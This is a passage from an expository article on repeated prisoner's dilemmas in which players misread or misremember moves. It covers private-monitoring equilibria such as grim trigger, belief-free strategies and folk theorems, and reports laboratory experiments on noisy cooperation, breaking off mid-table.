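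### Faulty memory across several games

People usually interact with the same person in more than one way, such as sharing a project at work and a lift home afterwards. They can "link" these games by responding to a defection in one with defections in both. This increases the punishment for defecting, but it also means that a single false memory can damage cooperation in both games.

*Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* simulates 100 players who each play two donation games with four neighbours. Cooperation costs 1 in each game and gives the partner 5 in game 1 and 3 in game 2. Players respond only to the last round, and their probabilities of cooperating evolve. In this part of the study, they may remember cooperation as defection or the reverse. When only memories of game 1 were faulty and players kept the games separate, raising the error rate reduced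 cooperation in game 1 from 94% to zero, while cooperation in game 2 stayed at around 85%. When players linked the games, cooperation in game 1 declined more slowly, but cooperation in game 2 fell from 83% to 61%, even though everyone remembered game 2 perfectly.

When memory was equally faulty in both games, cooperation faded quickly once the error rate reached about 30%. The invasion condition from the start of this section gives a similar figure. Even if Alice responds as sharply as possible, Bob gains from cooperating only if the benefit times (1 − 2ε) exceeds the cost, where ε is the error rate. The error rate must therefore stay below 33% when the benefit is three times the cost, and below 40% when it is five times the cost. Above that limit, Alice's replies depend too little on what Bob actually did for cooperation to benefit him.

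Cooperation survived error rates here that were many times higher than those that ended it in Ioannou's simulations, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Players in the multichannel model can forgive at random, which Ioannou's machines can't, and they deal with only four neighbours, which helps cooperators to cluster. The benefit of cooperation in game 1 is also large. A "critical error rate" from any one simulation should therefore be treated as weak evidence about other settings.

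Rossetti and colleagues study another kind of confusion, in which a player remembers both outcomes but attaches them to the wrong games. If Bob cooperated in game 1 and defected in game 2, Alice remembers the reverse. The mistake doesn't matter if Bob made the same move in both games. It also doesn't matter if Alice cooperates only with partners who cooperated in both, since she would punish him for defecting in either one.

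In simulations in which players gradually switch to strategies that would have earned them more, swapping memories between two games increased cooperation when the same partners played both. The errors gave players another reason to link the games strictly, which deters defection. When the two games involved different partners, the errors reduced cooperation slightly because players sometimes rewarded or punished the wrong person. Swapping memories is a much milder error than remembering cooperation as defection because players still remember the correct number of defections.

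Rossetti and colleagues also ran an experiment with 316 students, and the results were less encouraging about linking. In the game with the higher benefit, cooperation averaged 78.6% among students who played only one game, 60.5% among those who played two games with the same partner, and 62.4% among those who played two games with different partners. Students with a single partner did link the games: they cooperated 90.5% of the time in the high-benefit game if the partner had cooperated in both games, and 64.8% if the partner had cooperated only in that one. But confused memories can't fully explain the lower cooperation, because the gap was already there in the first round, when there were no past moves to remember.

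### Controlling a partner's payoff

When Alice's generosity q makes 3(1 − q)(1 − 2ε) equal to 1, Bob neither gains nor loses by cooperating, so his average payoff is the same whatever he does. Without errors, this happens at q = 2/3, and Bob averages 2 even if he always defects.

Such strategies belong to a family that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 and named zero-determinant strategies. A player using one can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, however the partner plays. Mamiya and Ichinose proved that when each player sees only a private and sometimes wrong signal, the only memory-1 strategies that can still do this are zero-determinant strategies and unconditional ones, just as without errors.

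However, errors reduce Alice's control over Bob's average payoff. In the model, his payoff also depends on his own noisy signal, so her influence weakens both when she misreads him and when he misreads her. With the example's payoffs doubled to the standard size, Alice can fix Bob's average anywhere from 0 to 2 under the model's equations if there are no errors, but only between about 0.43 and 1.58 if 10% of signals are wrong. At an error rate of about 21%, the range shrinks to nothing.

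Errors also break a guarantee that made tit-for-tat attractive. Without errors, a tit-for-tat player and her partner earn the same average in the long run, whoever the partner is. When 10% of signals are wrong in this model, she earns 0.20 against an unconditional defector, who earns 0.54, because she sometimes mistakes his defections for cooperation and cooperates in return. Against an unconditional cooperator, she earns 1.80 and he earns 1.46, because she sometimes defects after misreading his cooperation.

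Errors weaken extortion in a similar way. Some zero-determinant strategies guarantee, when there are no errors, that their user never earns less than the partner and takes most of any gain above mutual defection. When errors occur, the user can still ensure that any increase in the partner's payoff comes with a larger increase in her own, but she can no longer guarantee that she will earn at least as much as the partner when both payoffs are low.

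### Results that assume slips

The players' records can differ in Axelrod's rerun, Ioannou's runs with misreadings alone, both models of faulty memory, and Mamiya and Ichinose's proof. Many other evolutionary results concern slips, which both players see. Those results may not hold for misreadings, and each strategy has to be checked separately, because some that handle slips, such as contrite tit-for-tat, fail when moves are misread.

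*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that occasional slips can make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable, provided that the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high. Graser and van Veelen (2024), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, simulated evolving machines and found that as the slip rate rises from zero, cooperation and forgiveness first increase and then decline. The strategies that evolved often responded badly to situations that arise only after several errors, because these are too rare for selection to act on. Evolution may therefore be unable to produce strategies that meet Boyd's condition of being the best reply after every sequence, even when the only errors are slips.

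It is easy to check whether one result about slips also holds for misreadings. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) tested all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two states can play, in a game where players take turns and slip in 5% of their moves. At the standard payoffs, 77% of random starting populations ended up as a stable mix of seven strategies, with 83% of players using one called Forgiver. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, whatever the partner has done in the meantime. Most of the other populations ended up playing grim trigger.

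Forgiver recovers from misreadings, as it does from slips. If Alice and Bob both play Forgiver and she misreads his cooperation, she defects once, he answers with one defection, and both then cooperate. That is one defection fewer than after a slip. Forgiver also still resists defectors. At a misreading rate of 10%, two Forgiver players who take turns average 1.71 per round, while a defector who meets one averages 1.58, and the defector doesn't earn more until the rate reaches about 15%. Unconditional cooperators can still invade, since they earn 1.73 at the 10% rate. They can also invade when the errors are slips, but in Zagorsky and colleagues' alliance a few win-stay-lose-shift players exploit them and keep their numbers down. It is harder to say whether the alliance would persist in the same way under misreadings, because that depends on how all seven strategies do against each other.

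## Can self-interested players cooperate when each keeps a private record?

So far the players have followed fixed rules throughout each game, although evolution could replace rules that earned low payoffs. A self-interested player reconsiders her strategy during the game. When Alice sees what looks like a defection, she works out what Bob has probably done and seen, then chooses whatever gives her the highest expected payoff from that point on.

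Economists call this setting private monitoring. After each round, each player gets a noisy signal of the other's move, which the other player doesn't see. A classic example is secret price-cutting in a cartel. A firm sees its own sales fall but can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers have just bought less. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, considers observation errors a more general and perhaps more convincing example, since economic agents aren't rational enough to avoid them.

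Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. Without a shared signal, Alice has to guess what is in Bob's record to predict his next move, which depends on his guess about her record.

The examples below use the standard payoffs. Unless stated otherwise, each player independently misreads the other's move with probability ε = 5%, and the game continues to another round with probability δ = 0.95. A player gets a "good" signal when she sees cooperation and a "bad" signal when she sees defection.

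### Why Alice would ignore a bad signal

Suppose Alice and Bob both play grim trigger, so each cooperates until the first bad signal and then defects forever. In round 1 they both cooperate, but Alice gets a bad signal. Grim trigger now requires her to defect. But she knows that Bob's strategy is to cooperate in round 1, so the signal must be wrong. Bob has probably read her move correctly and will cooperate again.

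The table gives Alice's expected total payoff from round 2 onwards, with later rounds discounted by δ.

| Alice's choice | If Bob read her move correctly (95%) | If Bob misread it (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish as grim trigger requires | 3.15 | 0 | 2.99 |
| Carry on as if the signal had been good | 14.69 | −1.05 | 13.90 |

Alice does far better by ignoring the signal. Bob can work this out too, so he knows that a defection in round 1 would not be punished later. He therefore defects, and so does Alice. Round 2 is now the first round in which anyone might cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to it. The threat meant to support cooperation fails because neither player wants to carry it out.

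Win-stay-lose-shift has the same problem as grim trigger, even though it recovers from a misreading in two rounds. If Alice responded to a false signal in round 1, she would earn 3 and then 0 over the next two rounds. If she ignored it, she would earn 2 in each, so she would rather ignore it.

Sekiguchi describes a general result that Hitoshi Matsushima published in 1991. If the players' signals are independent, then in any equilibrium without randomisation they play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means constant defection. The theorem assumes, as Heller (2017) explains in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, that players don't base their choices on parts of their private history that make no difference to their payoffs. A signal about a move that Alice could already predict with certainty is such a part, because she learns nothing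 from it about Bob's move or, since the errors are independent, about what he saw.

Later in the game, a bad signal is stronger evidence that Bob has defected. If Alice sees one after a long run of good signals under grim trigger, it is about equally likely that she misread Bob's move or that he misread hers one round earlier and began to punish her. Allowing for everything Bob might have seen, there is a 46% chance that he will cooperate next round. That is still high enough for a patient player to keep cooperating. At δ = 0.95, Alice gains from punishing only if the chance is below about 8%, because she could lose so much future cooperation.

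### Starting with some suspicion

Sekiguchi published the first positive result in 1997. He made the partner's first move uncertain by having each player secretly choose at random, before the game begins, between grim trigger and defecting in every round. A bad signal in round 1 could then come from a partner who really is defecting, so the player has reason to act on it.

*Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) simplified the argument by describing a player's strategy in terms of μ, the probability that the partner is still following grim trigger. Alice updates μ by Bayes' rule after every round. She prefers to continue with grim trigger when μ is above a threshold and to defect for good when it is below. Since she has to be willing to choose at random between the two at the start, the threshold must equal her initial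 μ. Bob therefore has to start with grim trigger at exactly the probability that leaves Alice indifferent, and she has to do the same for him.

The equilibrium works only if good signals keep μ above the threshold and any bad signal pushes it below. That is impossible here with δ = 0.95, where the threshold is 8%, but becomes possible if the players are much less patient. With δ = 0.397, the threshold is 90%, and Alice's beliefs develop as follows.

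| What Alice has seen while cooperating | Probability that Bob is still following grim trigger |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% |
| One good signal | 94% |
| A long run of good signals | 95% |
| A bad signal in the first round | 30% |
| A bad signal after a long run of good ones | 46% |

When Bob was certain to cooperate in round 1, Alice's figure after a bad signal was 95%. The initial randomisation lowers it to the 30% in the table. Bob now defects in round 1 about 10% of the time, so a bad signal is more likely to come from a defection than from Alice misreading him, which has a 5% chance.

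Bhaskar and Obara use two devices to extend the result from impatient players to patient ones. One, which Glenn Ellison had introduced in another context, splits the game into separate games played in rotation. With 18 games, the first consists of rounds 1, 19, 37 and so on, the second of rounds 2, 20, 38 and so on, and players ignore what happened in one game when they play another. Each game's next round is 18 rounds away, so a discount factor of 0.95 per round becomes 0.95^18, or 0.397, within each game. At a 5% error rate, the players would average about 1.66 per round, compared with 2 for full cooperation.

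That average looks better than grim trigger's fragility would suggest because few of these games last long. When δ = 0.95, the players meet for 20 rounds on average, so they play most of the games they start only once or twice. A misreading still permanently ends cooperation in the game where it occurs.

The other device doesn't have this weakness, but it needs an event that both players can see, such as a coin toss. Before each new round, the players check it and, with a fixed probability, forget everything and start again. In the example, they would have to restart before 58% of rounds to lower the effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.397. They would still average 1.66, however long the game lasted, because a restart also ends any conflict caused by a misreading.

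As errors become rarer, players can start with grim trigger more often, and their payoffs approach those of full cooperation. Bhaskar and Obara prove this for every prisoner's dilemma and for groups of more than two players, extending Sekiguchi's original proof, which covered two players and a narrower class of payoffs. In a 2000 paper, Sekiguchi applies the same idea to barter, in which traders can secretly put less effort into the goods they supply and only the recipient learns their quality.

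### When both players usually see the same signal

Alice has an incentive to ignore a bad signal because she believes Bob saw nothing wrong. That belief is weaker if their errors tend to coincide. Suppose each player still misreads 5% of moves, but half of these errors happen to both players at once, perhaps because something disrupted the whole exchange. When Alice gets a bad signal in round 1, there is now an even chance that Bob got one too and is about to punish her. Bhaskar and Obara show that grim trigger can then be an equilibrium without initial randomisation, provided that players are impatient enough to punish at those odds.

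In *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2002) study the extreme case, in which the players nearly always see the same thing. For example, two business partners might judge their joint effort by a monthly sales report. The report is a poor guide to who worked hard, but both partners read it, and one misreads it only occasionally. This "almost-public" monitoring differs from almost-perfect monitoring because the shared signal may often be wrong about the moves, as long as the players rarely disagree about the signal.

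In their 2006 paper, Mailath and Morris prove that an equilibrium for public signals remains an equilibrium under a small amount of disagreement about those signals if it is strict and has bounded recall. Strict means that each player would lose by doing anything else, and bounded recall means that only the last few signals matter. With bounded recall, Alice needs to consider only whether Bob saw the same recent signals as she did. If disagreements are rare enough, he almost certainly did, and because the equilibrium is strict, the small chance that he didn't doesn't change her best move.

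Suppose the sales report is good 90% of the time if both partners cooperate and 40% of the time otherwise. Both partners cooperate after a good report and defect after a bad one. After a good report, Alice gains 1 immediately by defecting, but this lowers the chance of another good report by 50 percentage points, which reduces her later payoffs by about 1.8 at δ = 0.95. After a bad report, Bob will defect, so Alice would lose 1 by cooperating. The rule is a strict equilibrium, and the partners cooperate in 80% of rounds. If Alice misreads one report, she and Bob make different moves for one round, and then both act on the next report.

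Mailath and Morris use grim trigger, which doesn't have bounded recall, to show what can go wrong without it. Suppose the report is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.25 if neither does. Alice misreads a good report as bad and starts to defect. She is 99% sure that Bob saw a bad report too, but the next five reports she sees are good. While she defects, a good report is twice as likely if Bob is cooperating, so each one doubles the odds that he is. Bob sees these good reports as well, so if he was cooperating at first, he still is. The five reports raise the odds from 1:99 to 32:99, or a 24% chance, which at δ = 0.95 is enough to make her want to cooperate again. Grim trigger isn't an equilibrium here because it requires her to keep defecting.

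If good reports were less likely when one player cooperated than when neither did, the same run would make Alice more confident that Bob was punishing too, and grim trigger would survive. But this result depends on the signals being crude. If Alice can also distinguish two kinds of good report, and one is more common when Bob cooperates, a long enough run of that kind will again convince her that he has been cooperating all along. Mailath and Morris prove that the failure is general. If a strict equilibrium uses finitely many internal states and lets early signals affect play indefinitely, it stops being an equilibrium once the players have sufficiently rich private signals, however rarely they disagree.

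The practical harm may be smaller than the theorem suggests. If Bob is punishing, the chance of five good reports in a row is only about one in 1,000. When disagreements are rare, a player who kept to grim trigger anyway would lose very little on average. But grim trigger still fails the requirement that a player never has any reason to deviate. Economists insist on this requirement because a small doubt about what the other player will do can change what is best for both.

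It is less clear how much cooperation players give up by restricting themselves to bounded recall. Mailath and Morris cite an analysis by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota in which the range of equilibrium payoffs collapses for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, though that analysis also requires both players to act identically after every history. Mailath and Morris claimed in 2002 that bounded-recall strategies could support a wide range of payoffs, but in 2006 they conceded that the strategies in their proof didn't have bounded recall. Mailath and Olszewski later supplied a correct proof for signals that are both almost perfect and almost public. In general, their strategies have to depend on the round number, so that players act differently in different rounds even when the recent signals are the same.

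### Making the partner indifferent

When misreadings are independent, Alice can't count on Bob having seen what she saw. Michele Piccione found a way for her to choose her moves without needing to know his record, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki later found a simpler one. In both approaches, players randomise throughout the game, not only at the start.

Suppose Alice cooperates with probability p after a good signal and with probability q after a bad one. As with generous tit-for-tat, Bob weighs the cost c of cooperating against its effect on her next move. Cooperating makes her (p − q)(1 − 2ε) more likely to cooperate, which would be worth δb to him because it comes one round later. He is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting if

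δb(p − q)(1 − 2ε) = c,

or

p − q = c / [δb(1 − 2ε)].

This equation doesn't depend on what Alice has seen. Whether she is about to cooperate or punish, Bob gains the same amount from each of his options, so he doesn't need to guess which she will do. Because he is indifferent, he is willing to follow the same rule as Alice, which makes her indifferent too. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines a belief-free equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy remains optimal whatever that player believes about the other's private history.

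At the standard payoffs, with δ = 0.95 and ε = 5%, the equation gives p − q = 0.39. The most cooperative choice is p = 1, which makes q about 0.61. Alice then always cooperates after a good signal and forgives 61% of bad ones. This is generous tit-for-tat, and the formula for its long-run cooperation rate gives 97%.

This solves the problem that made grim trigger fail, because Alice is willing to punish after a bad signal even if she is nearly certain that Bob cooperated. Defecting gains her 1 this round but lowers the probability that Bob cooperates next round by 0.35, which loses her exactly 1 after discounting. Her total payoff is therefore the same whether or not she punishes.

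Less accurate signals require harsher replies, because each reply depends less on what Bob really did. The table gives the most cooperative equilibrium of this kind at δ = 0.95.

| Misreading rate ε | Probability q of forgiving a bad signal | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.61 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 93% |
| 20% | 0.42 | 82% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 59% |

At an error rate of about 32%, q reaches zero and the rule becomes plain tit-for-tat. Above that rate, no equilibrium of this form exists. The limit is slightly below the 33% found earlier for long games because discounting makes Alice's reply worth less to Bob.

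The equation fixes only the difference between p and q. At ε = 5%, players could also choose p = 0.39 and q = 0, so that they never cooperate after a bad signal and usually defect even after a good one. They would then cooperate 3% of the time, and neither could gain by behaving differently. The theory allows any cooperation rate from 3% to 97% with rules of this kind and doesn't predict which one players will settle on.

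The derivation is short because cooperating in the donation game lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. Olszewski (2007) chooses payoffs with the same property in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, also to keep the derivation short. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on the partner's move. Players can still make each other indifferent, but they need more than two probabilities, which must satisfy several linear equations at once.

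### What the folk theorems establish

A folk theorem describes which average payoffs patient players can sustain in equilibrium. Usually, they can sustain nearly any feasible payoffs that give each player more than she could secure on her own. In the standard game, a player can secure 0 by always defecting. The original results applied to games in which everybody saw every move, and for many years nobody knew whether anything similar held when records were private.

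Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that self-interested players can cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when each keeps a private record. If players are patient enough and their signals accurate enough, they can approximate any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone, even if their signals are independent. Players don't need to remember the full history, because finite machines that randomise can carry out the strategies.

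Olszewski explains how players can reach unequal payoffs. His example is a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, in which each player also gets 1 per round regardless of the moves. They earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Alice can average almost 2.5 while Bob averages about 1 if she defects in nearly half of the rounds regardless of what she has seen, and uses the other rounds to reward or punish Bob for his moves in every round. Bob then does equally well by cooperating or defecting, so he is willing to keep cooperating. Alice can't defect unconditionally in exactly half of the rounds, because after two bad signals she would then have to defect with a probability slightly above 1. Instead, she defects unconditionally in m rounds out of every 2m + 1, and a large enough m gets her as close to half as she likes.

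Ely and colleagues show that belief-free equilibria can't produce a folk theorem in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even as errors disappear. In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski modified the approach to prove a general folk theorem for almost perfect private monitoring. They divide the game into blocks of many rounds and make players indifferent only at the start of each block. Within a block, each player has to think about what the other has seen.

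Long blocks also help when signals are poor. Suppose a player misreads 20% of moves. One bad signal is weak evidence, but over 100 rounds she should see about 20 bad signals from a partner who always cooperates and about 80 from one who always defects. She will hardly ever confuse the two. Takuo Sugaya's 2022 folk theorem does not require almost perfect monitoring, and its players neither exchange messages nor watch a public coin. It does require each player to have enough possible signals, whereas Alice and Bob have only two. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication* (Sugaya, 2012) covers players who can also talk.

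These theorems show that private records don't rule out cooperation among self-interested players. But a folk theorem establishes only what is possible for very patient players, and in the prisoner's dilemma constant defection is always an equilibrium too. It doesn't show how Alice and Bob could find a cooperative equilibrium, or how much they will cooperate at a given error rate and δ.

### Why would an indifferent player follow the rule?

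In the belief-free equilibrium with 5% errors, Alice cooperates every time after a good signal and 61% of the time after a bad one. She gains the same amount from cooperating in both cases, so she has no incentive to treat them differently, yet Bob's incentive to cooperate depends entirely on her doing so.

John Harsanyi proposed the standard defence of randomised strategies in 1973. Real players' payoffs vary a little from day to day for reasons that only they know. Each player strictly prefers one move on any given day, but the choice looks random to everyone else. A randomised equilibrium is "purifiable" if it is the limit of such equilibria as the variations shrink. Players then don't have to randomise deliberately.

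This defence is awkward for belief-free strategies. Suppose Alice's cost of cooperating varies from day to day between 0.99 and 1.01. If Bob's expected replies make cooperating worth exactly 1 to her, she cooperates when her cost is below 1 and defects when it is above 1. Her last signal has no bearing on today's cost, so she treats good and bad signals alike, which leaves Bob with no reason to cooperate.

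Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) confirm the problem for the strategies that Ely and Välimäki used, when players see each other's moves correctly, in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. For almost every distribution of the private variations, the varied game has no equilibrium with one round of memory that is close to the original one. Pei (2023) also presents purification as a critique of mixed equilibria in games of that kind, in *Lecture 14*, on reputation with limited memory.

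Bhaskar and colleagues reply to this in the same paper by showing that players in the varied game, if they may use unlimited memory, can approximate any equilibrium in which every move always has some chance of being played. (The rule with p = 1 doesn't meet this requirement, but one with p slightly below 1 does.) So the objection is that the simplicity of belief-free equilibria, which was much of their appeal, may be misleading, not that the equilibria make no sense. Heller adds that Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria have a simple purification, presumably because players randomise only at the start and later signals give them real reasons to change course.

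Marcin Pęski's 2012 result, as summarised by Heller, is more pessimistic about cooperation. He assumed that strategies depend on a finite number of past rounds, that payoffs vary slightly in every round, and that players can receive infinitely many different signals that are suitably connected to one another. Under those assumptions, the only equilibria are those in which the play in each round would be an equilibrium if that round were played alone, so everybody defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

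### Can defectors take over?

Indifference causes another problem in a population. If every reply to the belief-free rule earns the same payoff, a newcomer who always defects loses nothing by defecting. The table gives average discounted payoffs at δ = 0.95 and ε = 5%, when the residents use p = 1 and q = 0.61.

| | Against a resident | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 1.94 | −0.65 |
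| Constant defector | 1.94 | 0 |

Defectors earn as much as residents when paired with a resident and more than residents when paired with a defector, so they earn more on average in any mixed population. When defectors make up 10% of the population, they average 1.75 and residents average 1.68. The defectors' share keeps growing until they have replaced all the residents.

Forgiving a little less would keep defectors out, but as before, it would also make unconditional cooperation the best reply. Generous tit-for-tat therefore can't both deter defectors by a comfortable margin and be an equilibrium.

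Heller proves that this weakness is general, using a deliberately mild test he calls weak stability. An equilibrium fails the test only if a series of invading strategies, each doing better than the one before, can lead the population to a strategy that resists every further invasion. The only belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that passes is defection in every round. The equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara constructed also fail. Their players must be indifferent at the start between grim trigger and constant defection, so constant defection is a best reply to the whole population, and it is the only best reply to itself. Heller also sketches how to extend the proof to equilibria that divide the game into blocks, including those in an earlier version of Sugaya's work.

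The result assumes that rare newcomers are the main threat to an equilibrium. Equilibria also have to survive small changes in what players can observe. Heller reports that Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2013 that, apart from exceptional cases, only belief-free equilibria do. Combining the two results, Heller suggests that defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands both rare newcomers and small changes in what players can observe.

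Cooperation can be stable if the players' signals are sufficiently correlated. Some of the strict equilibria that Mailath and Morris studied resist invasion, since any newcomer who plays differently earns less. In 2011, Kandori introduced "weakly belief-free" equilibria, which require a player to form correct beliefs about the partner's latest signal but not about anything earlier. With enough correlation, these equilibria can also be strict and still support substantial cooperation. Cooperation can also be stable when players can exchange messages.

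Heller leaves open whether any stable form of cooperation exists when players misread moves independently and can't exchange messages. He points out that the answer matters for antitrust law. If no stable form exists, firms that can't observe one another's prices, and whose sales figures are only weakly correlated, would need to communicate to collude, so banning communication would be an effective way to stop them.

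Heller thinks a solution might come from his work with Erik Mohlin on a different setting, in which strangers meet once and each sees a few of the other's past moves. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) adds a small number of people who follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff, which is enough to destroy belief-free cooperation. If defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector, full cooperation is impossible. If it gains more against a defector, people can sustain cooperation by cooperating with a partner who has no visible defections, defecting against one who has two or more, and sometimes defecting against one who has a single defection. They strictly prefer the prescribed move in the first two cases, which makes the arrangement much sturdier. The donation game falls exactly on the boundary between the two conditions, because defecting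 gains a player the same amount against either opponent.

If players follow belief-free equilibria, they should also be more forgiving when their signals are more accurate, because a smaller difference in treatment is then enough to keep the partner cooperating. At δ = 0.95, the gap between p and q should shrink from 0.44 to 0.36 as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Heller cites an experiment in which Matsushima, Tomohisa Tanaka and Tomomi Toyama found that people instead retaliated more severely when their signals were more accurate.

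## How do people play when they may have misread a move?

The calculations so far have taken the misreading rate ε as given. Most evidence on people's actual error rates comes from memory experiments. In one, published by Stevens and colleagues in 2011, participants watched simulated partners cooperate or defect, then tried to recall each partner's last move. They were wrong 10% to 24% of the time.

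Errors at those rates would greatly reduce cooperation in a repeated game. By the earlier formulas, two players using win-stay-lose-shift would cooperate 76% of the time at ε = 10% and 57% at ε = 24%. Two generous tit-for-tat players, forgiving as much as they can while still giving each other a reason to cooperate, would cooperate 94% and 77% of the time. Two neighbours might make fewer errors than the participants, who had to keep track of several partners at once. But they might also make more, because the participants saw clear-cut moves and only had to remember them, whereas people often have to judge whether something was a favour at all.

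Memory load also seems to affect which strategy people choose. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working Memory Constrains Human Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had some students play the dilemma without a break and others play the card game Memory between rounds. Without interruptions, most students' play resembled win-stay-lose-shift, which uses both players' last moves. With interruptions, more of them played like generous tit-for-tat, which uses only the partner's last move. This suggests that people use rules that need less memory when their memory is taxed, though the experiment doesn't give an error rate.

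People's memory errors also tend to flatter them. Across five experiments with 3,190 participants, *Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions* (Carlson et al., 2020) found that people remembered being more generous than they had been, even when accurate recall earned them money. The effect occurred mainly among people who had fallen short of their own standard of fairness, and it disappeared when they didn't feel responsible for the choice. The experiments weren't repeated games, but in a repeated game the same error would undermine contrite tit-for-tat, because its users accept punishment only if they remember defecting.

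Experimenters who study noisy games usually choose the error rate themselves. None of these experiments measures how often partners in an ordinary relationship disagree about what one of them did, so the gap in the evidence mentioned earlier remains.

### Private signals in the laboratory

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three kinds of information in the same prisoner's dilemma, with 206 participants at New York University. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. One group saw their partner's true moves. In the other two groups, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. The second group saw the signals about both players' moves, so if Alice cooperated and Bob got a wrong signal, she knew it. In the third group, each player saw only the signal about their partner's move, so Alice could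 not know that Bob had misread her, and the two could hold different records without realising it.

A player who cooperated gave up 8 points and gave the partner 30.4 on average. A player's earnings depended only on her own move and the signal she saw, so she could learn nothing more about the partner's move from her earnings. The experimenters also randomised earnings in the first group, with the same probabilities, so that the groups differed only in the information players had.

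The first two rows of the table cover the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience. For the group that saw true moves, a "good signal" means that the partner cooperated.

| | True moves | Both signals | Signal about partner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
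| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |

People with private signals cooperated as much as people who saw every move correctly. They made the same move as their partner in 66% of rounds, more often than if they had chosen independently. Theory gave little reason to expect results this good, because equilibrium cooperation with independent private errors requires players to randomise in a carefully balanced way.

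It is less clear whether sharing the signals helped. The group with shared signals cooperated significantly more than the group with private ones in the first round. Over all rounds it cooperated 12 percentage points more, but Aoyagi and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. With only four sessions per group, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Aoyagi and colleagues also cite a 2002 experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, who occasionally altered the payoffs that players saw. Players cooperated less if the experimenters never revealed the alterations than if they revealed them afterwards. Both results fit the idea that a misreading does more harm when the misread player doesn't know about it.

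To find out what strategies people were using, Aoyagi and colleagues drew up a list of candidates and assumed that each participant followed one of them with occasional lapses. They then estimated which mix of strategies would best explain everyone's moves. The three most common in each group were:

| True moves | Both signals | Signal about partner only |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, 31% | Always cooperate, 20% | Always defect, 27% |
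| Tit-for-tat, 18% | Always defect, 19% | Sum2, 20% |
| Grim trigger, 12% | Two tits for two tats, 16% | Grim trigger after three bad signals, 10% |

A player using two tits for two tats punishes for two rounds after two bad signals in a row. A Sum2 player keeps a running score of the partner's behaviour, which rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad signal, within fixed limits. The player cooperates unless the score is negative. If two Sum2 players have been cooperating for a while and Alice misreads a move, her score drops by one, but she keeps cooperating and the next good signal restores it. A misreading in the first round, however, would make her defect.

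Noise made people more lenient, meaning slower to start punishing. Lenient strategies made up an estimated 33% of the mix when players saw true moves, 48% when they saw both signals and 51% when signals were private. The evidence on forgiveness, meaning a return to cooperation after punishing, was mixed. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce how much noise lowers players' joint earnings.

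Evans and Sesmero made players infer each other's moves from noisy payoffs and found that people became harsher. Their participants mostly played tit-for-tat when there was no noise. With noise, more of them always defected, and those who responded to their partner mostly used unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger. Here too the players' records could differ, but the error rate depended on how each player interpreted her earnings.

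In an example from Evans and Sesmero, mutual cooperation pays 48 and being exploited pays 13, but each payoff varies randomly by up to 24 in either direction. A player who cooperates and earns between 24 and 37 therefore can't tell from her earnings whether her partner also cooperated. When both players cooperate, this happens 27% of the time, so a player who assumes defection whenever she is unsure misreads that share of her partner's cooperative moves. Assuming cooperation instead avoids those errors but misses 27% of real defections. The players also received a rough clue about their partner's earnings, which could help them decide.

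The two experiments may disagree partly because their payment schemes differed. Evans and Sesmero paid fixed amounts in the treatment without noise, so adding noise made earnings riskier and moves harder to read. People may have defected partly to avoid the worst payoffs. Aoyagi and colleagues ruled this out by randomising everyone's earnings.

### What happens when signals get worse

*Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) reports an experiment in which all signals were private and their error rate varied. Heller cites an experiment from an earlier stage of this project as evidence against the belief-free prediction. In the 2019 experiment, 224 students at the University of Tokyo each played five games averaging 30 rounds. Each student earned 60 points per round if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. A lone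 defector earned 70 and a lone cooperator 5, so cooperating lowered a student's own score by 10 points and raised the partner's by 55. Signals were wrong 10% of the time for half of the students and 30% of the time for the other half, so partners' records of past moves could differ in both groups.

| | 10% of signals wrong | 30% of signals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 90.5% | 74.8% |
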